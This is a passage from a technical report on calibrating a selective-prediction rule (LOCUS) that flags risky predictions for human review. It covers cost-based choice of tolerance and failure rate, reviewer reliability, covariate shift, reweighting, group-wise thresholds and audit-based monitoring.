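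But the user can't then also claim a joint rate of at most the chosen α, because the choice depends on loss bounds that the user calibrated on D₂. One solution is to choose α with the uncalibrated loss model and the validation sample, and to use D₂ only afterwards. Another is to cover every level at once, like the confidence band mentioned earlier. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of D₂, the joint rate is at most

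α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

for all α simultaneously, where n is the number of cases in D₂. With the 4,322 house sales and δ = 10%, the margin is 1.6 percentage points. A user who settles on α = 20% after trying every level can therefore still claim a joint rate of at most 21.6%, at 90% confidence.

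## How should the tolerance and the acceptable failure rate be set?

The tolerance τ should reflect how much harm an error does, and the acceptable failure rate α should reflect how the burden of a review compares with that of a large loss. Calibration makes a rule meet these two limits, but the user has to choose them.

### A $50 review and a $1,000 error

Suppose a review costs c and always catches a large loss, while a large loss that gets through costs C. Accepting the prediction at x then costs p(x) × C on average, and flagging it costs c. Accepting is cheaper if

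p(x) < c / C.

If a review costs $50 and an error costs $1,000, the limit is 5%.

This is the rejection rule from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, applied to large losses. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) generalize it to accepting an input when its expected loss is below the cost of rejecting it. They also prove that a user who starts from a target error rate or a fixed acceptance rate needs a cut-off on expected loss too. Hendrickx and colleagues add that a rejection must cost less than an error. If each review cost more than $1,000, the user would do better to accept everything.

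With LOCUS, the user sets α = c/C and keeps λ = τ, because the default rule approaches "accept if p(x) ≤ α" when the loss model is good. The loss model needs to be accurate mainly near the limit. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the limit a probability lies, so a house with p(x) = 1% and one with p(x) = 4% get the same decision. Errors that move a case across the limit change the decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

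The 5% limit applies to each case, and using it as the target rate η for the accepted cases as a whole would be an expensive mistake. The table shows the cost per 1,000 cases when p(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 60%, as in the earlier example.

| Rule | Reviews | Accepted large losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | $50,000 |
| Accept if p(x) ≤ 5% | 917 | 2.1 | $47,900 |
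| Accept until 5% of accepted cases have large losses | 833 | 8.3 | $50,000 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 300 | $300,000 |

The third rule saves no money, because when a share c/C of the accepted cases have large losses, an accepted case costs c on average, the same as a review. Accepting cases saves money only if the residual rate is below c/C.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost of a rejection as c(x), because some inputs can cost more to review than others. If checking a remote house takes a $200 site visit, the limit for that house is 20%. A LOCUS user can apply different levels to different kinds of house if the levels are fixed in advance, but the joint guarantee then holds only at the highest level in use.

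It can be hard to say how bad a missed large loss or a review is. Rabanser notes that this depends on domain knowledge, user preferences and the constraints of the application. Franc and colleagues mention cases where errors and rejections have different physical units, as with harm to a patient and an hour of a doctor's time. But only the ratio between the two matters, so a user can start with a value of α and check whether the ratio it implies is reasonable. Choosing α = 5% means treating one missed large loss as being as bad as 20 reviews.

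### Reviewers miss errors

Suppose the reviewer catches only a share s of large losses. Flagging x now costs c + (1 − s) p(x) C, and the user should accept if

p(x) < c / (sC).

A less reliable reviewer raises the limit because each review prevents fewer large losses on average. With the same costs as before, the limit is 6.25% if s = 80% and 10% if s = 50%. If s is 5% or lower, no review is worth its cost. Reviewers can also make good predictions worse. If they catch 80% of large losses but turn 2% of good predictions into large losses, the limit rises to (0.05 + 0.02) / (0.80 + 0.02), or 8.5%.

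Estimates of s vary widely. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is a reduction of 88%, which gives a limit of 5.7%. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one fabrication in 50 drafts, a record of procedures that nobody had performed. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. AI reviewers can miss far more. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), an AI system listed the facts in a consultation and flagged the clinical note if a critical fact was missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged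 2.7% of the complete ones. With a catch rate that low, the limit would be about 20%. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model that could look up only one line of a company's accounts caught 32% of planted defects.

None of these reviewers was checking numerical predictions flagged by a loss bound. A flag might make people more alert, or a long queue of false alarms might make them careless. The best way to find s is probably to slip cases with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

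Better tools can change both s and c. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers with an AI assistant were more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time. If the $50 review cost is all labour, it falls to between $33 and $38, and the limit with a perfect reviewer drops below 4%, which justifies flagging more inputs.

A weak reviewer can also let through far more large losses than the acceptance rule does. In the first table of 1,000 cases, the rule accepted 20 large losses and flagged 280. A reviewer who catches a third of those flagged misses about 187, roughly nine times as many as the rule accepted. A guarantee on the accepted cases does not cover these misses.

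*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) describes a similar problem in a simulation of food-benefit payments. It assumed that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors an AI flags, then varied that rate from 60% to 100%. In the design that combined AI flags with ordinary review, failed corrections did more harm than missed flags because unflagged cases could still go to ordinary review, while flagged cases got no second check.

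### When the number of reviews is fixed

Many users can't add review capacity one case at a time. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends limiting the rejection rate when rejections have no clear price and people's processing speed is the bottleneck. If staff can review 100 of 1,000 daily cases, the threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores. This threshold determines the residual rate, so the user can't choose that rate but should estimate and report it.

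The residual rate may be disappointing. With p(x) spread evenly between 0 and 60%, the rule flags the cases above 54%. These contain 57 of the 300 large losses, so 243 of the 900 accepted cases are bad, a residual rate of 27%. The cut-off also shows how much more capacity would be worth. At $1,000 per error, reviewing one more case just below 54% would prevent about $540 of expected losses for $50. But if staff could review 950 cases a day, the cost rule would still flag only 917, and the remaining capacity should go unused.

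Denis and colleagues work out this approach for numerical predictions. For a rejection budget ε, they set the cut-off at the 1 − ε quantile of the estimated variance. Computing this quantile requires only inputs, so they use a separate unlabelled sample. With N unlabelled cases, the average gap between the actual rejection rate and the budget shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A LOCUS user can do the same with recent cases whose outcomes are still unknown, using the estimated exceedance probability as the score.

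In tests on airfoil noise, with about 300 unlabelled cases and a rejection budget of 20%, the rule accepted 80% of test cases on average, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Rejecting half of the cases halved the squared error of a random forest. Meeting the budget doesn't ensure that rejections reduce the error. On a data set about toxicity to fish, the error of a support vector machine did not fall steadily as the rule rejected more cases. The error did fall steadily when a random forest estimated the variance instead, so the original variance estimates were probably poor.

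Denis and colleagues consider the main drawback of their approach to be that a case just inside the cut-off gets no human attention, even if it deserves some. The workload also fluctuates. With 1,000 independent cases a day and a threshold at the true 90th percentile, the number of flags has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so it exceeds 100 on nearly half of days. Setting the threshold at about the 91.5th percentile would keep it at or below 100 on roughly 95% of days. If decisions can wait until evening, the user can rank the day's cases and review the top 100.

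### A tolerance from a professional standard

In some fields, a professional body has already chosen the tolerance. Before a patient receives intensity-modulated radiotherapy, hospital physicists deliver the plan to a measuring device and compare the measured dose with the intended one at many points, which is slow. The *gamma passing rate* is the percentage of points that agree within set limits on dose and position. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommends a tolerance of 95%.

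*Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (He, Adam and colleagues, 2025) aims to skip the measurement for plans that are almost certain to pass. The method predicts each plan's passing rate from measures of its complexity, puts an interval around the prediction, and accepts the plan only if the whole interval is above 95%. In this report's terms, the loss is 100 minus the passing rate, the tolerance is 5, and the loss bound is the upper end of the interval for this loss.

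Earlier models predicted the passing rate with a mean absolute error of about one percentage point or less, but caught only 56% to 69% of failing plans. He et al. wanted to catch all of them. The table shows their results on 988 plans from one machine at Johns Hopkins, split at random.

| Method | Failing plans caught | Measurements saved |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 0% | 95% |
| Standard conformal interval | 100% | 0% |
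| Conformal risk control | 100% | 27% |
| Their method, which also trains the network with the risk limit in mind | 100% | 75% |

The guarantee had little to do with the impressive result of saving 75% of measurements without missing a failing plan. It limited the share of all plans that fail and are still accepted to 10%. Only 19 of the 988 plans (1.9%) failed, so accepting every plan would have met the limit. He and colleagues also acknowledge that their training method may lose the theoretical coverage guarantee. The perfect sensitivity was therefore observed on a few failing plans rather than guaranteed. Even if all 19 had been test cases, catching every one would be compatible with a true miss rate of 15%, at 95% confidence.

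The cost rule would suggest a much lower α. If treating a patient with a failing plan is as bad as making 1,000 unnecessary measurements, α should be 0.1%. The conformal quantile at that level exists only with at least 999 calibration cases, more than the whole data set. A user can therefore know which tolerance and failure rate they want but have too little data to enforce them.

### What the predictor's losses can tell the user

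Without a professional standard, the user has to decide how large an error would do real harm. It helps to know what the predictor can achieve. *Diagnostic Tool for Out-of-Sample Model Evaluation* (Hult, Zachariah and Stoica, 2023) gives a method for calculating a limit on the loss that will hold for at least a chosen share of future predictions, at a chosen confidence.

The main example is a model of house prices in California, with 150 calibration cases. The average error is about $35,000. At 90% confidence, 80% of errors in a very long run of predictions will be below about $60,000. To get this figure, the user finds the 90th percentile of a binomial distribution with 150 trials and success probability 80%, which is 126, and takes the 127th smallest calibration loss. For a batch of only 30 predictions, the figure rises to $70,000, because a small batch can by chance contain unusually many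 large errors. For a single prediction, the 90% limit is close to $80,000.

At a tolerance of $60,000, up to a fifth of predictions may have large losses. At $25,000, the share could be about half, and a user who needs errors that small should probably look for a better predictor before tuning any threshold.

Users shouldn't set the tolerance from the losses alone. For their benchmarks, Barreto and colleagues set it so that 30% of losses counted as large. That would be a poor policy for a real user, because if every loss doubled, the tolerance would double too, and 30% of losses would still count as large.

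### A loss of $71,000 and a loss of $1.2 million

The main objection to a single tolerance is that a loss just above it counts the same as one many times larger, like the earlier errors of $71,000 and $1.2 million. As a result, inputs with higher expected losses can be accepted first. Suppose one house has a 10% chance of an $80,000 error and another has a 5% chance of a $1 million error, with no error otherwise. Ranking by p(x) accepts the second house first, although its expected loss is $50,000 and the first house's is $8,000.

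The loss bound doesn't remove the problem, because at α = 10% it limits how often a loss exceeds the bound but not by how much.

If harm grows in proportion to the error, a limit on the expected loss is more suitable. Conformal risk control, as explained earlier, provides one for losses with a known maximum B. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) writes its condition as a limit on the average loss over the n calibration cases, which must be at most

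α − (B − α) / n,

where α is now the limit on the expected loss. A flagged case counts as a loss of zero.

The correction is small for counts and large for dollars. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% limit on accepted large losses, the observed rate can be at most 9.91%. In the earlier example, with a $7,000 limit on the average accepted loss and errors capped at $1.5 million, the observed average can be at most $5,507. Reducing the correction to 1% of the limit takes 900 calibration cases for the count and about 21,300 for the dollars. In unfavourable cases, the expected loss can be nearly $3,000 below the limit, based on the gap of 2B/(n + 1) that Angelopoulos and colleagues derived. The cap also brings back a weaker form of the original objection, because all losses above $1.5 million count the same.

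An average can still hide rare disasters. A loss of $1.4 million in one case out of 200 averages $7,000, and so does a loss of $7,000 in every case. A user who fears the first pattern can limit the average of the worst losses, which finance calls *expected shortfall*. For any amount q, the average of the worst share β of losses is at most

q + (expected excess over q) / β,

because each of those losses is at most q plus its excess. This turns the limit into one on an expected loss, so conformal risk control applies again. For example, to keep the worst 1% of accepted losses below $300,000 on average, a user could fix q at $200,000 in advance and limit the expected excess to 1% of $100,000, or $1,000.

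For each limit, the table gives the smallest calibration sample that allows the rule to accept at least one case. All four limits apply to averages over all cases, including flagged ones.

| Limit | Known maximum needed | Calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted losses above $70,000 in at most 10% of cases | no | 9 |
| Accepted losses above $500,000 in at most 1% of cases | no | 99 |
| Average accepted loss of at most $7,000 | yes | 214 |
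| Worst 1% of accepted losses average at most $300,000 | yes | 1,299 |

A useful rule needs several times these numbers, because at the minimum a single bad calibration case with a low score can make the rule accept almost nothing.

A second tolerance is probably the most practical protection for a LOCUS user. The rule would accept a house only if its bound at α = 10% is at most $70,000 and its bound at α = 1% is at most $500,000. Both joint guarantees then hold, and the second bound needs only a new conformal quantile because the loss model stays the same. But the 1% bound depends on the far tail of the loss model, where D₁ contains few cases. If the model's error in the tail varies from house to house, the rule will flag some houses unnecessarily and accept others it should have flagged.

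## What happens to the rule when cases change after calibration?

The rule's guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. If the population changes, the rule can break its guarantee without the user noticing. The fraction of cases flagged is the only figure the user can track without knowing outcomes, and it can stay constant while large losses become more common.

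### The same number of flags, but more large losses

Suppose houses fall into three groups, and the loss bounds are too low in group B.

| Group | Decision | Chance of a large loss | Share at calibration | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | accept | 1% | 50% | 20% |
| B | accept | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| C | flag | any | 40% | 40% |

At calibration, group B is small, so the bounds can still hold for 90% of all houses. The joint large-loss rate is 0.5% + 4% = 4.5%, and the residual rate is 7.5%. A year later, the rule still flags 40% of houses, but the joint rate is 16.2%, which breaks the 10% limit, and the residual rate is 27%.

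This is a *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the losses at any given input keep the same distribution. The relation between inputs and losses can also change, but that doesn't affect the flagged fraction, because the loss bound depends only on the input. In the earlier exponential example, with scales between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 2 and α = 10%, doubling every loss makes the bounds fail in 32% of cases instead of 10%. The residual rate rises from 2.5% to 11.9% and the joint rate from 2.2% to 10.3%, while the flagged fraction stays at 13.1%.

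A rise in the flagged fraction can also be misleading, because the error rate among unflagged cases may have risen too. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* set a threshold so that the model Qwen3-4B would be wrong on at most 10% of the science questions it answered. When a new prompt asked for explicit reasoning, the share of questions the model answered fell from 87% to 67%, while its error rate on those answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibrating on the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of questions.

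### Reweighting the calibration cases

If only the distribution of inputs has changed, the old calibration cases can still be used if each is weighted. The weight w(x) is the frequency of input x among new cases divided by its frequency at calibration. In the example, it is 0.4 for group A, 4 for B and 1 for C.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* replaces the conformal quantile with a weighted one. For LOCUS, t becomes the smallest W value for which the calibration cases at or below it make up at least 1 − α of the total weight, which includes the new case's weight. If the new case makes up more than α of the total, the bound is infinite and the rule flags the case.

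Bai and Jin weight SCoRE in the same way. For large losses under the all-cases limit, the weighted rule accepts x if

(w(x) + weight of calibration cases with a large loss and a score up to s(x)) / (w(x) + weight of all calibration cases) ≤ α.

With 1,000 calibration houses in the original proportions, groups A and B contain 5 and 40 large losses. Without weights, these make up less than 5% of the sample, so the rule accepts both groups. With weights, they count as 5 × 0.4 + 40 × 4 = 162 out of 1,000, the new joint rate. If the score ranks A as safer than B, the rule still accepts all of A, but it accepts a B house only if at most 23 of the 40 B houses with large losses have scores no higher than its own. Bai and Jin prove that, when the weights are known, the weighted rule keeps the joint rate in the new population at or below α. They prove the same for a weighted version of their accepted-cases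 limit.

Weighting makes the sample less informative. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns that coverage then varies more from sample to sample, and mentions a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). Here that is 1,000² / 2,080, so the 1,000 weighted houses are about as informative as 480 unweighted ones.

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that the average squared weight, here 2.08, determines how precise the calibration is, and that the largest weight stops mattering as the number of calibration cases n grows. If the weights are unrelated to where the bounds fail, the variance of the true success rate is about 2.08 α(1 − α)/n, which gives a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points instead of 0.9. The standard deviation is larger when the failures are mostly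 in heavily weighted cases, as in group B. If the average squared weight is infinite, the error no longer shrinks like 1/√n. For one family of such shifts it can shrink like 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times as many cases instead of four.

No weighting helps with a kind of house that was absent at calibration.

### When the weights are estimates

In practice a user has to estimate the weights. A common way, which requires no outcome data, is to train a classifier to tell recent inputs from calibration inputs and convert its probabilities into frequency ratios.

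When the weights are estimated, the guarantee holds only in the limit. Bai and Jin prove that the joint rate ends up at or below α if the estimated weights converge to the true ones. If the weights also meet a balancing condition, it is enough for either the weights or a model of the expected loss to converge.

SCoRE's success on the drug data is only weak evidence that estimated weights work, because the shift there was mild. The true weights depended on molecular weight and could differ by at most a factor of two. The risk also stayed within its limits in simulations, including one with a harder shift, where the weights differed by up to a factor of about six.

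Pournaderi shows that coverage can vary less with estimated weights than with the true weights when a user fits a simple parametric model of the weights partly on the calibration inputs. To measure that variation by resampling, the user has to re-estimate the weights in each resample. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) offers a finite-sample certificate instead. It caps the weights and runs the method at a stricter level, and its analysis covers estimated weights.

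Calibrating on a small number of newly labeled cases can work better than reweighting. The hierarchical study took a threshold calibrated for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of exam questions, MMLU-Pro, and applied it to another, ARC Challenge. The old threshold let the model answer 29% of the new questions, and reweighting raised this to 38%. Calibrating on new questions alone gave 28% with 50 labels, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. With 25 labels the model could answer nothing, because even zero errors on 25 questions isn't enough to certify an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence.

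### The LOCUS adjustment for sparse data

LOCUS guards against unfamiliar inputs with the sparse-data adjustment described earlier. On house prices with the network, Barreto and colleagues found that the adjustment raised coverage from 90.3% to 92.4%, while the acceptance rate fell from 14.0% to 11.7% and the residual rate from 4.9% to 4.0%. Per 1,000 houses, the rule accepted 23 fewer, about two of which had large losses. That is roughly 10% of the dropped houses, about twice the 4.9% rate among all houses accepted without the adjustment. With BART, the adjustment did not help. The acceptance rate rose slightly from 15.8% to 16.1%, and the residual rate rose from 5.0% to 5.6%.

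All these figures come from randomly shuffled data, so the test houses resemble the calibration houses. The paper didn't test the adjustment under a shift, although that is where it should matter most. A simple test would be to calibrate on some districts and predict prices in others.

Even if it works there, it can only react to isolated inputs. It would miss growth in group B if D₁ contained many B houses, and it can't respond when the losses at familiar inputs change.

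### Separate limits for separate groups

A user who can name the groups in advance can protect against a change in their mix without using weights. If at most 10% of the accepted cases in each group have large losses, the same is true of any mixture of the groups.

The hierarchical study, from July 2026, tested this idea on three language models and 1,172 ARC questions. The models could abstain, and the error rate among answered questions had to be at most 10%, with 95% confidence. The method arranges groups in a tree, which in this study had all questions at the top and easy, medium and hard questions below. It uses exact binomial limits to set a threshold for each group, and divides the allowed 5% chance of exceeding the error limit among the groups. It first checks a question against the threshold of its own group. If the question fails, the method checks it against the threshold of the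 level above, which is set using only questions that the groups below left unanswered.

| Model | Answered, one threshold | Answered, by group | Error rate, one threshold | Error rate, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

The group-wise method never exceeded the 10% limit in 500 trials with Qwen or Llama, and exceeded it in 3% of trials with Gemma. But it reduced the share of questions answered by 21 to 37 percentage points.

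A single threshold exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials even with no shift, about twice the intended 5%. The paper attributes this to the small calibration sample. Another likely cause is that the procedure tries 100 thresholds without correcting for the search. When hard questions made up a third of the calibration questions but half of the test questions, the single threshold exceeded the limit in 47% of trials with Qwen and 32% with Llama. Separate thresholds for the three difficulty groups, without the tree, never exceeded it with these two models.

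However, most of the protection came from answering fewer questions. When the single threshold was tightened to answer as many questions as the group-wise method, the worst-off group exceeded the limit about equally rarely under both, except with Gemma under the shift (8.6% of trials against 5.4%). The advantage of the group-wise method is that users can find a safe operating point without knowing in advance how many questions to answer.

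### Repeated readings from one machine or patient

Ten thousand readings from 20 patients carry much less information than 10,000 independent readings. If each patient contributes 500 readings, and large losses in two readings from the same patient have a correlation of 0.2, the sample estimates the large-loss rate about as precisely as roughly 100 independent readings would, since 10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.2) ≈ 100. The counting argument also fails, because a reading from a new patient isn't exchangeable with readings that come in blocks from patients in the calibration set.

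The remedy is to treat each whole series as one calibration case. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) does this for a monitor that checks predictions of how long an engine will last. The monitor looks at windows of 30 operating cycles, and neighbouring windows share 29 of them. When it was calibrated on individual windows to raise false alarms on 5% of them, it raised false alarms on 14.0% in one of the engine data sets. When it was calibrated on whole engine histories, the rate was 2.7% across all the data sets. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from a single data set. Part of the excess over 5% may also come from the monitor's design, since each window's score depends on which earlier windows the monitor let through.

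The same construction works for accepted large losses. With bounds built from other machines, let Sᵢ(λ) be the share of machine i's readings that are accepted at threshold λ and have a large loss. With m calibration machines, the user takes the largest λ for which

(S₁(λ) + … + Sₘ(λ) + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ α.

If whole machines are exchangeable, conformal risk control limits the expected share of a new machine's readings that the rule gets wrong to α. Calibration requires at least nine machines for a 10% limit and 19 for a 5% limit, however many readings each provides. The limit is an average over machines, so at 10% the rule could still be wrong on every reading from one machine in ten.

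### Reviewed cases are a biased sample

After deployment, reviewers find out the outcomes of flagged cases, but the outcomes of accepted cases may never be known. In the first table of 1,000 cases, 47% of flagged cases had large losses, compared with 5% of accepted cases and 30% of all cases.

Recalibrating on the flagged cases alone can make the bounds too low or too high for accepted cases. Suppose an exponential loss model is right for the accepted houses, but the true average loss at flagged houses is only 0.7 s(x). Calibrating at α = 10% on flagged houses then gives a bound of 1.61 s(x) instead of 2.30 s(x), and losses at the accepted houses exceed this bound 20% of the time. If the model instead understates losses at flagged houses, the new bounds are too high elsewhere and cause needless flags. Reweighting the flagged cases can't correct either error, because none of them resembles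 an accepted case.

A random audit does repair it. Suppose the user reviews all 600 flagged cases and a random 10% of the 400 accepted ones. Each audited case represents ten accepted cases, so it gets a weight of 10, while each flagged case gets a weight of 1. These weights are exact because the user chose the audit probability, and weighted calibration keeps its finite-sample guarantee if the cases are independent. By the rule of thumb above, the 640 labels are equivalent to about 217 equally weighted ones.

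The user can also estimate the residual rate directly from the audited cases, with the exact binomial limits given earlier. Suppose the user audits 100 accepted cases and raises an alarm if ten or more have large losses. If the true residual rate is 5%, the chance of a false alarm is 2.8%. If the rate has risen to 15%, the audit has a 94% chance of detecting the increase.

At $50 per review and $1,000 per error, 100 audits cost $5,000. If the error rate among accepted cases rises from 5% to 15%, the extra errors cost $40,000 for every 400 accepted cases. The audit can pay for itself if reviewers check the audited cases before anyone acts on the predictions, because reviews break even at a 5% error rate.

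The cases with the lowest bounds need a fair share of audits, even if most audits go to cases close to the threshold. If the loss model is badly wrong about some group, as with B, that group's bad predictions may be among those with the lowest bounds. Uneven auditing leaves the estimate unbiased if each audited case is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being audited.

Reviewers' mistakes also affect the audit. In the hierarchical study, randomly flipping 5% of calibration labels reduced the share of questions the method answered from 85% to 57% without raising its error rate. Random flips don't raise the error rate because they turn more right answers into apparent errors than the reverse. A reviewer who overlooks large losses, however, makes them look rarer than they are. If the reviewer catches 80% of them, a true residual rate of 10% looks like 8%.

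### Monitoring and adjusting the threshold

Repeated checks create false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to fresh data every week for 20 weeks, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. An *anytime-valid* test avoids this because its error rate covers all the times the user might check.

One such test starts with a score of 1. After each audited case, the user multiplies the score by 3 if the loss was large and by 0.895 if it wasn't. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at a residual rate of 15% divided by its probability at 5%. If the true rate stays at or below 5%, the chance of a false alarm, meaning that the score ever reaches 20, is at most 5%. If the rate is 15% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 50 audited cases on average. A long run without large losses makes the score tiny and delays a later alarm, so the user should restart the test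 regularly, although each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm of up to 5%.

A user can also adjust the threshold continuously, as adaptive conformal methods do with the level. With a target rate η and a step g, each audited large loss lowers λ by g(1 − η), and each audited loss within the tolerance raises it by gη. At η = 5% and g = $1,000, these changes are $950 and $50. Adding them up over T audited cases gives

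observed large-loss rate = η + (starting λ − final λ) / (gT).

If λ falls from $70,000 to $50,000 over 1,000 audits, the rate over those audits was 7%. As long as λ stays within a fixed range, the rate approaches 5%, even if the population keeps changing. But this is an average over past cases, so it is little help in predicting the next one. If λ drops so low that the rule accepts nothing, audits stop and λ cannot recover on its own, so the user has to restart it using reviewed cases.

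Published methods cover parts of this problem. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* lists an anytime-valid form of conformal risk control and an online method that uses partial feedback to learn when a language model should abstain. It also notes that existing extensions of conformal risk control to weighted or non-exchangeable data do not limit the loss among accepted cases.
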